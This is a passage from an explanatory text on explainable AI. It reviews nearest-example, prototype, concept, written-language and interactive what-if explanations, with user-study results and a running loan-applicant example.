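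To test the method, Haunschmid and colleagues fed only the top pieces of 100 songs back into two tagging models. The models gave the original tag more often than they did with pieces chosen by an earlier version of LIME for music. No listeners took part, so the test supports the method's fidelity but not its usefulness to people. The separation program recognises only a few kinds of source, and it can add noises that were not in the recording. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out that sources have an advantage over image segments because every song has the same set. An auditor can therefore count how often the vocals mattered across a whole collection.

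Both variants give the recipient something recognisable, but neither shows which quality of the voice or the car made the difference.

### Showing similar cases

Another approach is to show the recipient other pictures that the model treats as similar. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and images with similar lists are alike as far as that layer is concerned. To find the nearest examples, the software records the list $h(x)$ for the new image and does the same for training images $x_i$. It then calculates the distance

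$$d(x, x_i) = \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

which is the square root of the summed squared differences. It shows the images with the smallest distances.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared three nearest examples with heat maps by asking 320 non-experts to judge whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the label, the classifier's confidence score and three random pictures of the predicted class, so the nearest examples could help only if they were more useful than ordinary ones. A third of the test images were adversarial: the researchers had made tiny changes to the pixels to cause an error. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

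| Explanation added | ImageNet (1,000 varied categories) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The map of the most conspicuous object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier. It did about as well as Grad-CAM, so people seem to have gained little from Grad-CAM's information about the model. The nearest examples did better than both on ImageNet. If the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could reject the label.

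With dog breeds, showing people the nearest examples lowered their accuracy. Most people can't tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog, so three pictures of the wrong breed looked like good evidence for that breed. The harm was greatest on adversarial images, where both examples and heat maps tended to make people accept the classifier's mistakes. On unaltered dog photographs, with easy and hard cases weighted by how often they occur in practice, people shown nearest examples were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone. Nearest examples are therefore a reasonable choice when the recipient can tell the possible answers apart, but risky when only an expert could.

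The risk comes partly from the choice of examples. Nguyen and colleagues' software searched only the class that the model had predicted, so all three pictures supported the prediction. A lender that did the same for the refused applicant might show her three other refused applicants, each with two late payments and a debt between 45 and 55 thousand. She would learn that the lender had been consistent. An approved applicant with the same income, two late payments and a debt of 40 thousand would be more useful, because that example would also be a counterfactual explanation. For images, a designer could show the nearest examples of the second most likely class beside those of the most likely class, so that the recipient can compare them.

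### Matching parts to prototypes

A whole picture leaves the recipient to guess which part made it similar. ProtoPNet, a network from 2019, narrows this down by comparing parts. During training it learns a set of prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that stand for a class. For bird species it learns ten per species, or 2,000 for 200 species. Given a new photograph, it looks for the region most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for every species:

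$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, \max_r\, \text{sim}(z_r, p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is a prototype, $z_r$ is the network's description of region $r$, and $w_{cj}$ is the weight of that prototype for species $c$. Suppose one species has prototypes for a striped head and a pale throat, with similarities of 3 and 1, and another has prototypes with similarities of 2 and 1.5. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the first species wins by 4 to 3.5. The recipient sees each prototype next to the region it matched. ProtoTree, a related model, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present.

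These models need no surrogate, because the comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the prediction. But recipients can follow the comparisons only if the pairs that the model treats as similar also look similar to them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this as part of a set of studies with 950 people. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's was only 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either. A person may see two striped heads where the network has matched the background colour, and the display would not show the difference.

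Kim and colleagues also compared the prototype models with two kinds of heat map on bird photographs. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and tried to choose the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct species chosen from four, when the model was right |
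|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct species from the heat maps only 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not run this task for the prototype models.

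*HIVE* may have put prototypes at a disadvantage. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes it for hiding the strength of each match and for separating the prototypes by species, which many of these models don't do. The 2023 paper also considers people's ratings of vague qualities unreliable. These criticisms are fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because participants in their pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision points, and participants judged only the last two on a path. If the full explanation is too much for people and the shortened one misrepresents the model, prototypes are a poor fit for recipients in a hurry.

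People still have trouble noticing wrong predictions when they use newer prototype methods. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to an already trained network, reports that people could distinguish the explanations of the two most likely classes better than chance, but had trouble recognising wrong predictions. *ProDG* (2026), which generates its prototypes instead of taking them from training photographs, also found that people chose the better-matching explanation more often than chance on ImageNet, but choosing between two explanations is easier than noticing that a single one supports a wrong prediction.

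*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different setting, in which prototypes were used to explain a program that drives a car in a racing game. In a study with two groups of 25 people, prototypes helped participants anticipate the program's failures without making them more confident overall. The study compared prototypes only with no explanation, so a few ordinary examples might have helped as much. Still, the result suggests that prototypes can help people learn how a system tends to fail, even if they are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

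Before using a prototype, a designer can check whether people's understanding of it matches how the model uses it. *DisParQ* (2026) tested this by showing 120 people a prototype beside a new image with four marked regions and asking them which region the model had matched to the prototype. Some prototypes fail because their patches show several different things, such as a wing in one photograph and a branch in another. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users repair these prototypes by sorting the patches into two concepts, and recruited 54 people to try this on images of birds, cars and pets.

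### Explaining with named concepts

A prototype leaves recipients to describe the resemblance themselves, while a concept explanation gives them a word for it, such as "striped". Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend supplementing heat maps with this kind of information. They mention Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV, 2018), which lets users test how much "striped" matters to a model's predictions of "zebra".

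The user begins by collecting pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The software runs both sets through the network and records the list of numbers that each picture produces at one layer. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept's direction $v$. To find out whether the concept matters for one photograph, the software calculates how fast the zebra score $f$ changes as the photograph's numbers $h$ move in that direction:

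$$S = \nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the score rises by 2 per unit of the first number and falls by 1 per unit of the second. Then $S = 0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1$, so making the image slightly more "striped" raises its zebra score. TCAV normally reports the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive, which describes the whole class. It also repeats the procedure with different random pictures, because almost any two sets of images yield some direction.

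A concept bottleneck model bases its prediction on concepts that people have chosen. People first label the training photographs with these concepts, and one part of the model learns to predict the labels. A second part, usually a simple one, predicts the class from the concept scores alone. If the model gives a bird 0.9 for "striped wing" and 0.1 for "yellow crown", and a species has weights of 2 and 3 for those concepts, the species scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. A birdwatcher who can see a yellow crown could correct that concept's score to 1, which raises the species' score to 4.8.

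Both methods depend on the concept the model has learnt for a word matching what the person means by it, and it may not. Kim and colleagues cite work by Margeloiu and colleagues showing that the concepts learnt by bottleneck models did not correspond to real-world ones. For example, the number labelled "yellow crown" may also depend on the leaves that usually surround that species. The recipient would then read a sensible explanation of a prediction that the model made for another reason.

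Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, identified three further problems with methods that explain a finished model using a separate set of labelled images:

- Different sets of images led to very different explanations of the same model, so an auditor should repeat the analysis with a second set.
- The concepts were often harder for a model to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises zebras easily but stripes only with difficulty, it probably doesn't recognise zebras by their stripes. Ramaswamy and colleagues would use only concepts that are easy to learn.
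- Existing methods used hundreds or thousands of concepts, but their studies with people put the useful limit at 32 or fewer.

Some methods find concepts automatically and show each one as a group of pictures without a name, so the designer has to check whether people see the same thing in the group. *ConEx* (2026) tested this with 58 participants, who matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five such groups and described each group they recognised in one or two words. The researchers then measured how similar different people's descriptions were. If one person writes "beak" and another writes "branch" for the same group, the concept isn't ready to use in an explanation.

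### What users of a bird app wanted

Most of these studies used recruits who had no interest in the answer. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) instead interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers showed them mock-ups of different explanations. The users mainly wanted practical information that would help them work with the app, such as how to photograph a bird so that the app could identify it, and cared less about technical details. They preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, as prototypes and concepts do, because they themselves identify birds by their parts.

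That is a good reason to offer such explanations, but people may not use them well. In Kim and colleagues' studies, participants said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had led many of them to believe wrong predictions.

Two or three named concepts would best help a Merlin user who wants to know what to look for next time, provided someone has checked that the model uses those concepts. A user who doubts the identification needs photographs of the most likely species and its closest alternative, with the differences pointed out if they are hard to see. A heat map is enough for a developer who suspects the app is responding to the bird feeder.

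## Explaining in written language

A designer can put any of these explanations into sentences. The refused loan applicant, for example, could receive a letter giving the same three shares as her bar chart. The letter could also include information the chart leaves out, such as the application the lender compared hers with. But the writer could just as easily add a claim that nobody had checked against the model, and the applicant would have no way to spot it.

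### Filling in a template

The simplest way to turn scores into prose is a template, which is fixed wording with gaps for names and numbers. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used one. Their software computes the SHAP values for a case and separates the features that support the prediction from those that count against it. It turns each feature into a phrase, noting whether a number is above or below average. It then states the prediction, gives the supporting features in order of importance as reasons, and adds the others as a caveat. With the reference applicant in place of the average, the loan applicant would read:

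> We predict a refusal because the debt of 50 thousand and the 2 late payments are above the reference values. The income of 42 thousand counted against this prediction because it is above the reference value.

The last sentence is good news for her, but she could easily read it as another point against her, because the template describes the prediction instead of her application. Someone at the lender can fix the wording once, and it will be right in every later letter. This control is the main advantage of templates. Cedro and Martens (2026) acknowledge it in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, but find that templates often produce unnatural and rigid text.

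Even a well-worded template doesn't help a recipient who doesn't know what the features are. Rossberg and colleagues tried to solve this before training the model by asking people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one for predicting whether phone customers will leave and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. For each dataset, they took the eight or nine most informative features and trained one model on the five that people understood best. They trained a second model on the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. In the medical data, the first model used age and weight where the second used serum creatinine and a measurement labelled only "Gtp".

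Choosing the familiar features barely changed accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on smokers and non-smokers, was 75.5% with them and 75.4% without. However, forests trained on all 24 medical features averaged 83.1%, so limiting the explanation to five features may have lowered accuracy considerably.

In September 2026, 59 people rated explanations from both models on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. Their estimated chance of choosing the one with familiar features was 64.5% for the phone data and 71.5% for the medical data. A direct comparison can reveal differences that separate ratings miss, but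 both methods measured how well people felt they understood. The loan applicant would gain little from a switch to familiar features, because she already knows what debt, income and late payments are.

### Giving the scores to a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write less rigid prose from the same scores. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), David Martens and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write narrative explanations from SHAP values and counterfactuals. A narrative explanation presents the features as connected prose. Cedro and Martens distinguish it from a description, which only lists the features.

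*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) sets out a four-step procedure. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses much the same steps to generate its texts.

1. **Select the features.** The software sorts them by the size of their SHAP values and keeps the top few, four in this case.
2. **Add values and context.** Each row of a table contains a feature's name, SHAP value, actual value, average value and a short description. The prompt also explains the task, the data and SHAP, and gives the predicted probability.
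3. **Generate the text.** The prompt asks for about ten sentences of connected prose that convey each feature's importance and direction, and suggest why it might have had that effect.
4. **Check the text.** A second language model extracts the claims, and the software compares them with the table.

The reasons suggested in the third step come from the language model's general knowledge. SHAP can show that a football team's two goals raised its predicted chance of winning an award, but not that this was because scoring is a key part of a good performance. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and judge their plausibility separately from faithfulness.

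Connected prose can also add an order of events. In a credit narrative from Cedro and Martens, the model "starts by looking at" the amount requested, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. SHAP values contain no such sequence because they average over every possible order of the features. The description they compare with this narrative gives age "a SHAP contribution of -0.12" without explaining that a negative number favours the applicant. The narrative makes the direction clear, but a better template could do that too.

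Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how much a text reads like a narrative, because empty tautologies could match or beat good explanations on standard measures of text quality. One tests whether the order of the sentences matters, as it would not in a list, by shuffling them and measuring how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. But a text with an invented sequence could also do well on this test, so the designer needs to check its faithfulness separately.

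### One faithful letter and one that slips

Here is a letter that stays within the applicant's Shapley shares:

> Your application scored 40 points, and approval requires 50. We compared it with an application that scored 55. Your debt of 50 thousand, compared with 30 thousand in that application, lowered your score by 17.5 points. Your income of 42 thousand, compared with 30 thousand, raised it by 10 points. Your 2 late payments, compared with 1, lowered it by 7.5 points.

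A language model might instead produce this:

> Your application scored 40 points, and approval takes 50. Your debt of 50 thousand was the main problem and lowered your score by 17.5 points. Your income of 42 thousand added 10 points, because people who earn more find it easier to repay. Your 2 late payments took off 7.5 points. Paying off some of your debt and earning more would improve your chances next time.

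More income would not help the applicant, who is already past the lender's cap. The second letter is friendlier and seems more useful, but it wrongly turns "your income helped" into advice to "earn more".

The usual checks miss this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extract the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each feature, and calculate the proportion that match the table:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{\text{features given the correct rank}}{\text{features mentioned}}$$

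Sign agreement and value agreement work the same way, except that value agreement counts only features whose values appear in the text. The second letter lists debt first, income second and late payments third, with the right directions and values, so it scores 100% on all three measures. A letter that swapped income and late payments would have a rank agreement of only one in three, although it would do the applicant much less harm.

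These checks do catch other errors. The extraction model flagged all 60 texts that the researchers had generated from scrambled SHAP values, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts written by people. Four language models from 2024 gave the right direction for at least 96% of features when they worked from correct tables. When the researchers reversed every sign and the order of importance, between 15% and 31% of the directions in the models' texts still matched the original table. About 4% would have matched if the models had copied the reversed signs as reliably as the correct ones.

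The models seem to have replaced some implausible directions with sensible ones, which could hide what an auditor most needs to find. The third lender from the earlier example subtracts points for income above 40 thousand, so an income of 60 thousand has a share of −8. A language model might write that this income helped, and the sign check would catch the error.

To judge the assumptions, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a sentence. If the sentence has $N$ tokens and the model gives them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

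$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

If each token in a sentence had a probability of one in ten, the sentence would have a perplexity of 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. It didn't rise consistently for texts generated from the reversed tables, perhaps because the models had generated plausible reasons for implausible claims. The reason in the applicant's letter, that people who earn more find it easier to repay, would also have low perplexity.

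*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to grade written explanations. One part, the Narrator, writes an explanation from each feature's name, value and SHAP value, imitating the style of a few sample texts. The other part, the Grader, scores the explanation for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. If the score is too low, the software can show the recipient a chart instead.

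The Grader agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 texts for accuracy and on 96% of another 50 for completeness. The inaccurate texts in that test had wrong values or wrong directions, so the result doesn't show whether the Grader would detect bad advice. The Grader also marked down some texts that may have been correct. For example, every text in one set about suspicious PDF files got no points for accuracy, while a second set about such files got full marks. The low scores may be because the first set used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the Grader had no typical size to compare it with.

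Sample texts improved the style of the Narrator's explanations but made them less accurate. Without samples, the Narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy, 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With five hand-written samples, fluency rose to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The highest total score came from using one hand-written sample and three generated ones that the Grader had already approved, with an accuracy of 3.8.

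### Catching "earn more"

Software that reviews a written explanation has to check what supports each sentence, as well as whether the numbers are right. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The system records the graph's relationships and values in a ledger and generates the text from that ledger. Fixed rules then check the text for wrong names, values or directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims, and a researcher reads the result.

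A ledger for the first letter would contain the two scores, the pass mark, and the values and shares of the three features. None of these entries describes what would happen if the applicant earned more, so a rule against unsupported claims should reject advice to do so. It should also reject "pay off some of your debt", because no entry shows how much would be enough.

| Check | What it asks | Does it catch "earn more"? |
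|---|---|---|
| Rank, sign and value agreement | Does the text match the table of shares? | No |
| Perplexity | Is the stated reason plausible? | No |
| Accuracy grade from a language model | Does the text fit the explanation? | Perhaps, but nobody tested it on advice |
| Ledger of facts | Does an entry support this claim? | Yes, if the rules cover advice |
| Running the model again | What does she score with a higher income? | Yes, she still scores 40 |

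Running the model again also produces the facts needed for better advice. With those results in the ledger, the first letter could end like this:

> If your debt had been 40 thousand and everything else the same, you would have scored 55 and got the loan. You would also have got it with one late payment instead of two, so please check that our record is right. A higher income would not have changed your score.

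The last sentence is worth including even though the letter doesn't advise her to earn more. Most readers in the chart experiments by Collaris and colleagues mistook shares for the effect of a change, and the applicant may misread "10 points in your favour" in the same way.

Adding another language model doesn't guarantee a check for errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) points out that MAINLE, an earlier system with four cooperating language-model agents, automated the whole process but had no agent to find and repair errors.

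### Text and charts in a cancer-risk tool

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. It compared SHAP with occlusion, which resets one feature to a reference value, leaves the others alone and measures how much the prediction changes. For the loan applicant, occlusion gives −20 for debt, +10 for income and −10 for late payments. Unlike Shapley shares, these don't add up to the 15-point difference between her and the reference applicant.

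Occlusion is easier to put into words than Shapley values. "Your second late payment lowered your score by 10 points" is true, since she would have scored 50 without it. The sentence would be false if it gave her Shapley share of 7.5 points instead. Rago and colleagues showed occlusion as a chart or text, but showed SHAP only as a chart because they couldn't find a simple wording that represented it properly.

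The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw four invented patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an occlusion explanation. Half of the participants saw the occlusion explanations as charts, and half saw them as text. Everyone rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
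| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Occlusion text got significantly higher ratings than the SHAP chart in both groups, while the occlusion chart did not. The public also rated the text higher than the occlusion chart, which showed the same values, and this suggests that the wording accounted for the difference. The students showed no such preference.

Participants then chose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Most did about as well as guessing. Only the students judging occlusion did reliably better, with about 39% correct (odds of 0.64 to 1). Neither group was significantly better at recognising one method than the other. The results show that people could give an explanation a middling or good rating without knowing what its numbers meant. Rago and colleagues combined occlusion charts and text for this test, so it can't show which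 format people understood better.

The percentages were easy to misread as portions of a patient's risk. Anyone who read them that way would have been confused, because the six changes listed in the example patient's text add up to about 108 percentage points, while her predicted risk was 31.9%. Presenting the same numbers in a chart wouldn't have helped.

### When a story helps

Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to read the same facts either as a direct text, which listed relationships and values, or as a story about fictional characters. Both groups also saw the causal graph and answered six questions about private tutoring and test scores, and about interest rates and the economy. The questions were about causes in general, so the results apply only indirectly to explanations of single predictions.

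Readers of the story answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for readers of the direct text. The planned main analysis did not find a significant difference (odds ratio 1.55, confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10). A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across people, found a small but significant advantage for the story. Because 77% of participants answered every question correctly, there was little room for improvement.

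The story helped most with questions about which factors to hold constant. For example, tutoring may affect test scores partly by reducing sleep, so comparing only students who sleep equally long would hide part of its effect. Story readers were 9 percentage points ahead on these questions in the second analysis. They also felt more present in the situation, but they didn't trust the model more. This is some evidence that connected prose can help people reason without making them more trusting.

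In a second study, 24 people could switch freely between the graph, the direct text and the story. All used the graph or its values to orient themselves. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative, and some used the story when they didn't know the subject. Seven found the story's characters or plot distracting, and 22 mentioned that long, repetitive or technical text was a burden to read. One participant asked for a line chart showing the effect of a single variable, much like a response curve.

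These results support putting a short text beside a chart, with more detail for readers who want it. The applicant's letter could begin with the two changes that would have got her the loan, then list the shares below them. The letter doesn't need a story because she already understands debt.

### Does fluent text only make people more confident?

Critics worry that good prose makes people believe an explanation without understanding it any better. Many favourable results don't rule this out. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for instance, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by a language model from SHAP values increased trust in the prediction, but the survey didn't test whether they would have noticed a wrong prediction.

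*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, measured how far 63 surgeons and physicians changed their decisions to follow AI advice about ordering blood products before surgery. The doctors made a decision, saw the advice, and could then change their decision. Each doctor saw six cases with the result alone, six with SHAP plots added, and six with both SHAP plots and a clinical explanation. A score of 0 meant the doctor didn't move towards the advice, and 1 meant they moved all the way to it. Among senior faculty, the average scores were 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP plots and 0.73 with both. Among residents, who are still in training, they were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73.

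The clinical explanation clearly increased doctors' acceptance of the advice. But doctors saw it in addition to the SHAP plot, so the extra information may have mattered more than the wording. Greater acceptance is good only if the advice is right, or if doctors can still reject it when it's wrong.

In a *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its predictions in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the diagnosis whether or not it was correct, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that people often found vague explanations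 more convincing, and that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

Correct explanations don't necessarily make up for the harm misleading ones do. Teng, Tan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students for *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026). Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

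The medical studies are strong evidence that fluent text can persuade people of a wrong answer. They don't show that a chart would have been safer, and in the loan study by VanNostrand and colleagues, the format made no detectable difference to understanding. Finding an explanation useful also doesn't always lead people to follow the AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study of sepsis treatment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI.

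The risk depends on what the reader has to decide. The loan applicant mainly risks acting on false advice, since she isn't asked to approve the lender's decision. The lender can prevent this by checking the advice against the model before writing the letter. A doctor has to judge whether the prediction is right, and a text that faithfully describes a wrong prediction may make her more likely to accept it. The *Nature Medicine* study found that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so the software should ask the doctor for her diagnosis first.

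## Letting the recipient change inputs and settings

A letter covers only the questions its writer thought of. The refused applicant's letter mentions her debt of 40 thousand, but she may also want to know what would happen if she took a pay cut next year. The lender could let her change inputs such as her income and see the new prediction, instead of writing a longer letter.

Interactive controls can change the model's input, the display of the explanation, or the way the explanation is computed. A what-if tool lets an applicant edit her application and see how the model scores the edited version. Display controls let her sort, filter or enlarge the explanation without changing its numbers. Computation settings, such as the choice of reference applicant, change those numbers even though her application and the model stay the same.

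### A what-if session on the loan

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built an interface that lets users change a model's inputs and see whether the prediction changes. One version is for models that predict, for example, whether a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release. It shows the defendant's real profile beside a copy that users can edit, with sliders for numbers such as age and prior arrests, and buttons or menus for features such as gender and type of offence. A table next to the profiles lists every feature with its weight in the model. In another version, for a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies, users click on a word to delete it and click again to restore it.

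A console for the loan model needs only three controls. The applicant might use it like this:

| What she does | Income, debt, late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opens her application | 42, 50, 2 | 40 |
| Raises her income to 60 | 60, 50, 2 | 40 |
| Puts her income back and lowers her debt to 45 | 42, 45, 2 | 42.5 |
| Lowers her debt further, to 40 | 42, 40, 2 | 55 |
| Keeps that debt and lowers her income to 34 | 34, 40, 2 | 49 |
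| Restores everything, then removes one late payment | 42, 50, 1 | 50 |

Her bar chart showed income counting 10 points in her favour and debt counting 17.5 against her, but it couldn't show how changing either would affect her score. A higher income would add nothing. Paying off 5 thousand of debt would gain her only 2.5 points, but paying off the next 5 thousand would gain 12.5. If she had stopped after trying a debt of 45 thousand, she might have concluded that paying off debt was hardly worth the effort.

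The applicant found out that a pay cut could lose her the loan only because she left her debt at 40 when she tested a lower income. If she had first put her debt back to 50, lowering her income to 34 would have taken her score from 40 to 34, and the lender would have refused her at both scores.

Many people undo each edit before trying another. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. Some of the mock-ups had six menus for editing the photograph, each with two options for one part of the bird, such as a red or a blue wing. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and reversed it before trying another. The menus allow 64 versions of the bird, but someone who works this way sees at most seven.

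This habit can hide a way to get the loan. The applicant from the discussion of anchors has an income of 30, a debt of 50 and two late payments. The lender would still refuse her if she only cut her debt to 40 or only had one late payment removed. Making both changes would bring her score to 50 and get her the loan, but she might give up after trying each one separately.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest limiting people to one edit at a time, because 11 participants struggled to tell which edit had caused which change. In the loan example, people could then never find the successful combination. It seems better to let people change one feature per step but keep their earlier changes, with a running list of scores like the table above. The software could also test pairs of changes and point out any that succeed.

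### Knowing the model better doesn't always improve decisions

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn more about a model when they can experiment with it. The 199 online participants studied a model that used 15 attributes to sort applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". People with an interactive version could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision, while those with a static version could only scroll through fixed examples. Some interactive and some static versions also had a bar showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

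Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the model would do. For three of these, the researchers hid the attribute's name so that nobody could rely on common-sense assumptions, such as that better grades help. The averages below are calculated from the regression coefficients that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
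| Static examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static examples with the bar | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with the bar | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The interactive versions led to 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers than the matching static versions and took people a little over 4 minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report larger differences of 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because they counted the control group as static. They found no evidence that the benefit depended on education or technical knowledge, and the version used made no difference to people's trust in the model.

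This is good evidence that experimenting helps people understand a model, although some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on it. The model was also easy to explore because it was linear. A given change to one attribute changed the score by the same amount whatever the others were, so people who changed one attribute at a time missed very little. The loan model would be harder to learn this way because debt and late payments interact.

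Liu and colleagues tested whether a what-if console helps people make better decisions of their own. Crowd workers predicted what defendants would do, or which profession a biography described, with either static or interactive help from a model. The interactive version didn't make their predictions more accurate, although people judging defendants found it more useful. A further analysis of the defendant tasks found that people with the interactive version were more likely to fixate on age and race and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

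These results are compatible, because someone can learn exactly how a model treats debt without learning whether a particular applicant will repay. The applicant only needs to know how the lender's model will score her, so the test by Cheng and colleagues is closer to her situation. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model is in a similar position to the crowd workers.

Other studies have been more favourable. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 experiments and other user studies in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* and concluded that interactive explanations take longer but seem more useful to people and improve the joint performance of people and AI. Results were mixed on whether interactivity increases mental effort or makes people overconfident. The review covers many kinds of interaction, including conversation, so its overall conclusion doesn't show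 whether a loan officer would benefit from sliders.

### Sorting, filtering and stepping through an explanation

Display controls can reveal patterns that a single chart cannot. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik) describes SHAPRap, an interface that explains predictions of default risk to people without technical training. It looks like a spreadsheet, with one loan request per row and one feature per column. Each cell's colour shows that feature's Shapley share, with red for features that raise the risk and green for those that lower it. Users can sort by any column to group applicants with the same value, and hover over a cell to read a sentence explaining it.

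SHAPRap also draws a box plot for each value of a feature, showing the shares that value has received across the dataset. The box covers the middle half of the shares. A narrow box means the value nearly always counts for about the same amount, while a wide one means its share depends on the applicant's other features. If one applicant's share lies more than one and a half box widths outside the box, SHAPRap adds an orange mark to warn users not to generalise from it. Hovering over the mark highlights other unusual shares in the same row, because those features may interact with the marked one.

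In the loan model, two late payments have a share of −5 for anyone with a debt of 40 or less and −7.5 for anyone with a higher debt. A loan officer who noticed this spread could sort the table by late payments and see that every share of −7.5 belongs to someone with a debt above 40, revealing an interaction that the applicant's own bar chart doesn't show. If fewer than a quarter of the people with two late payments had such high debts, the box would shrink to a line at −5, and the applicant's −7.5 would get an orange mark.

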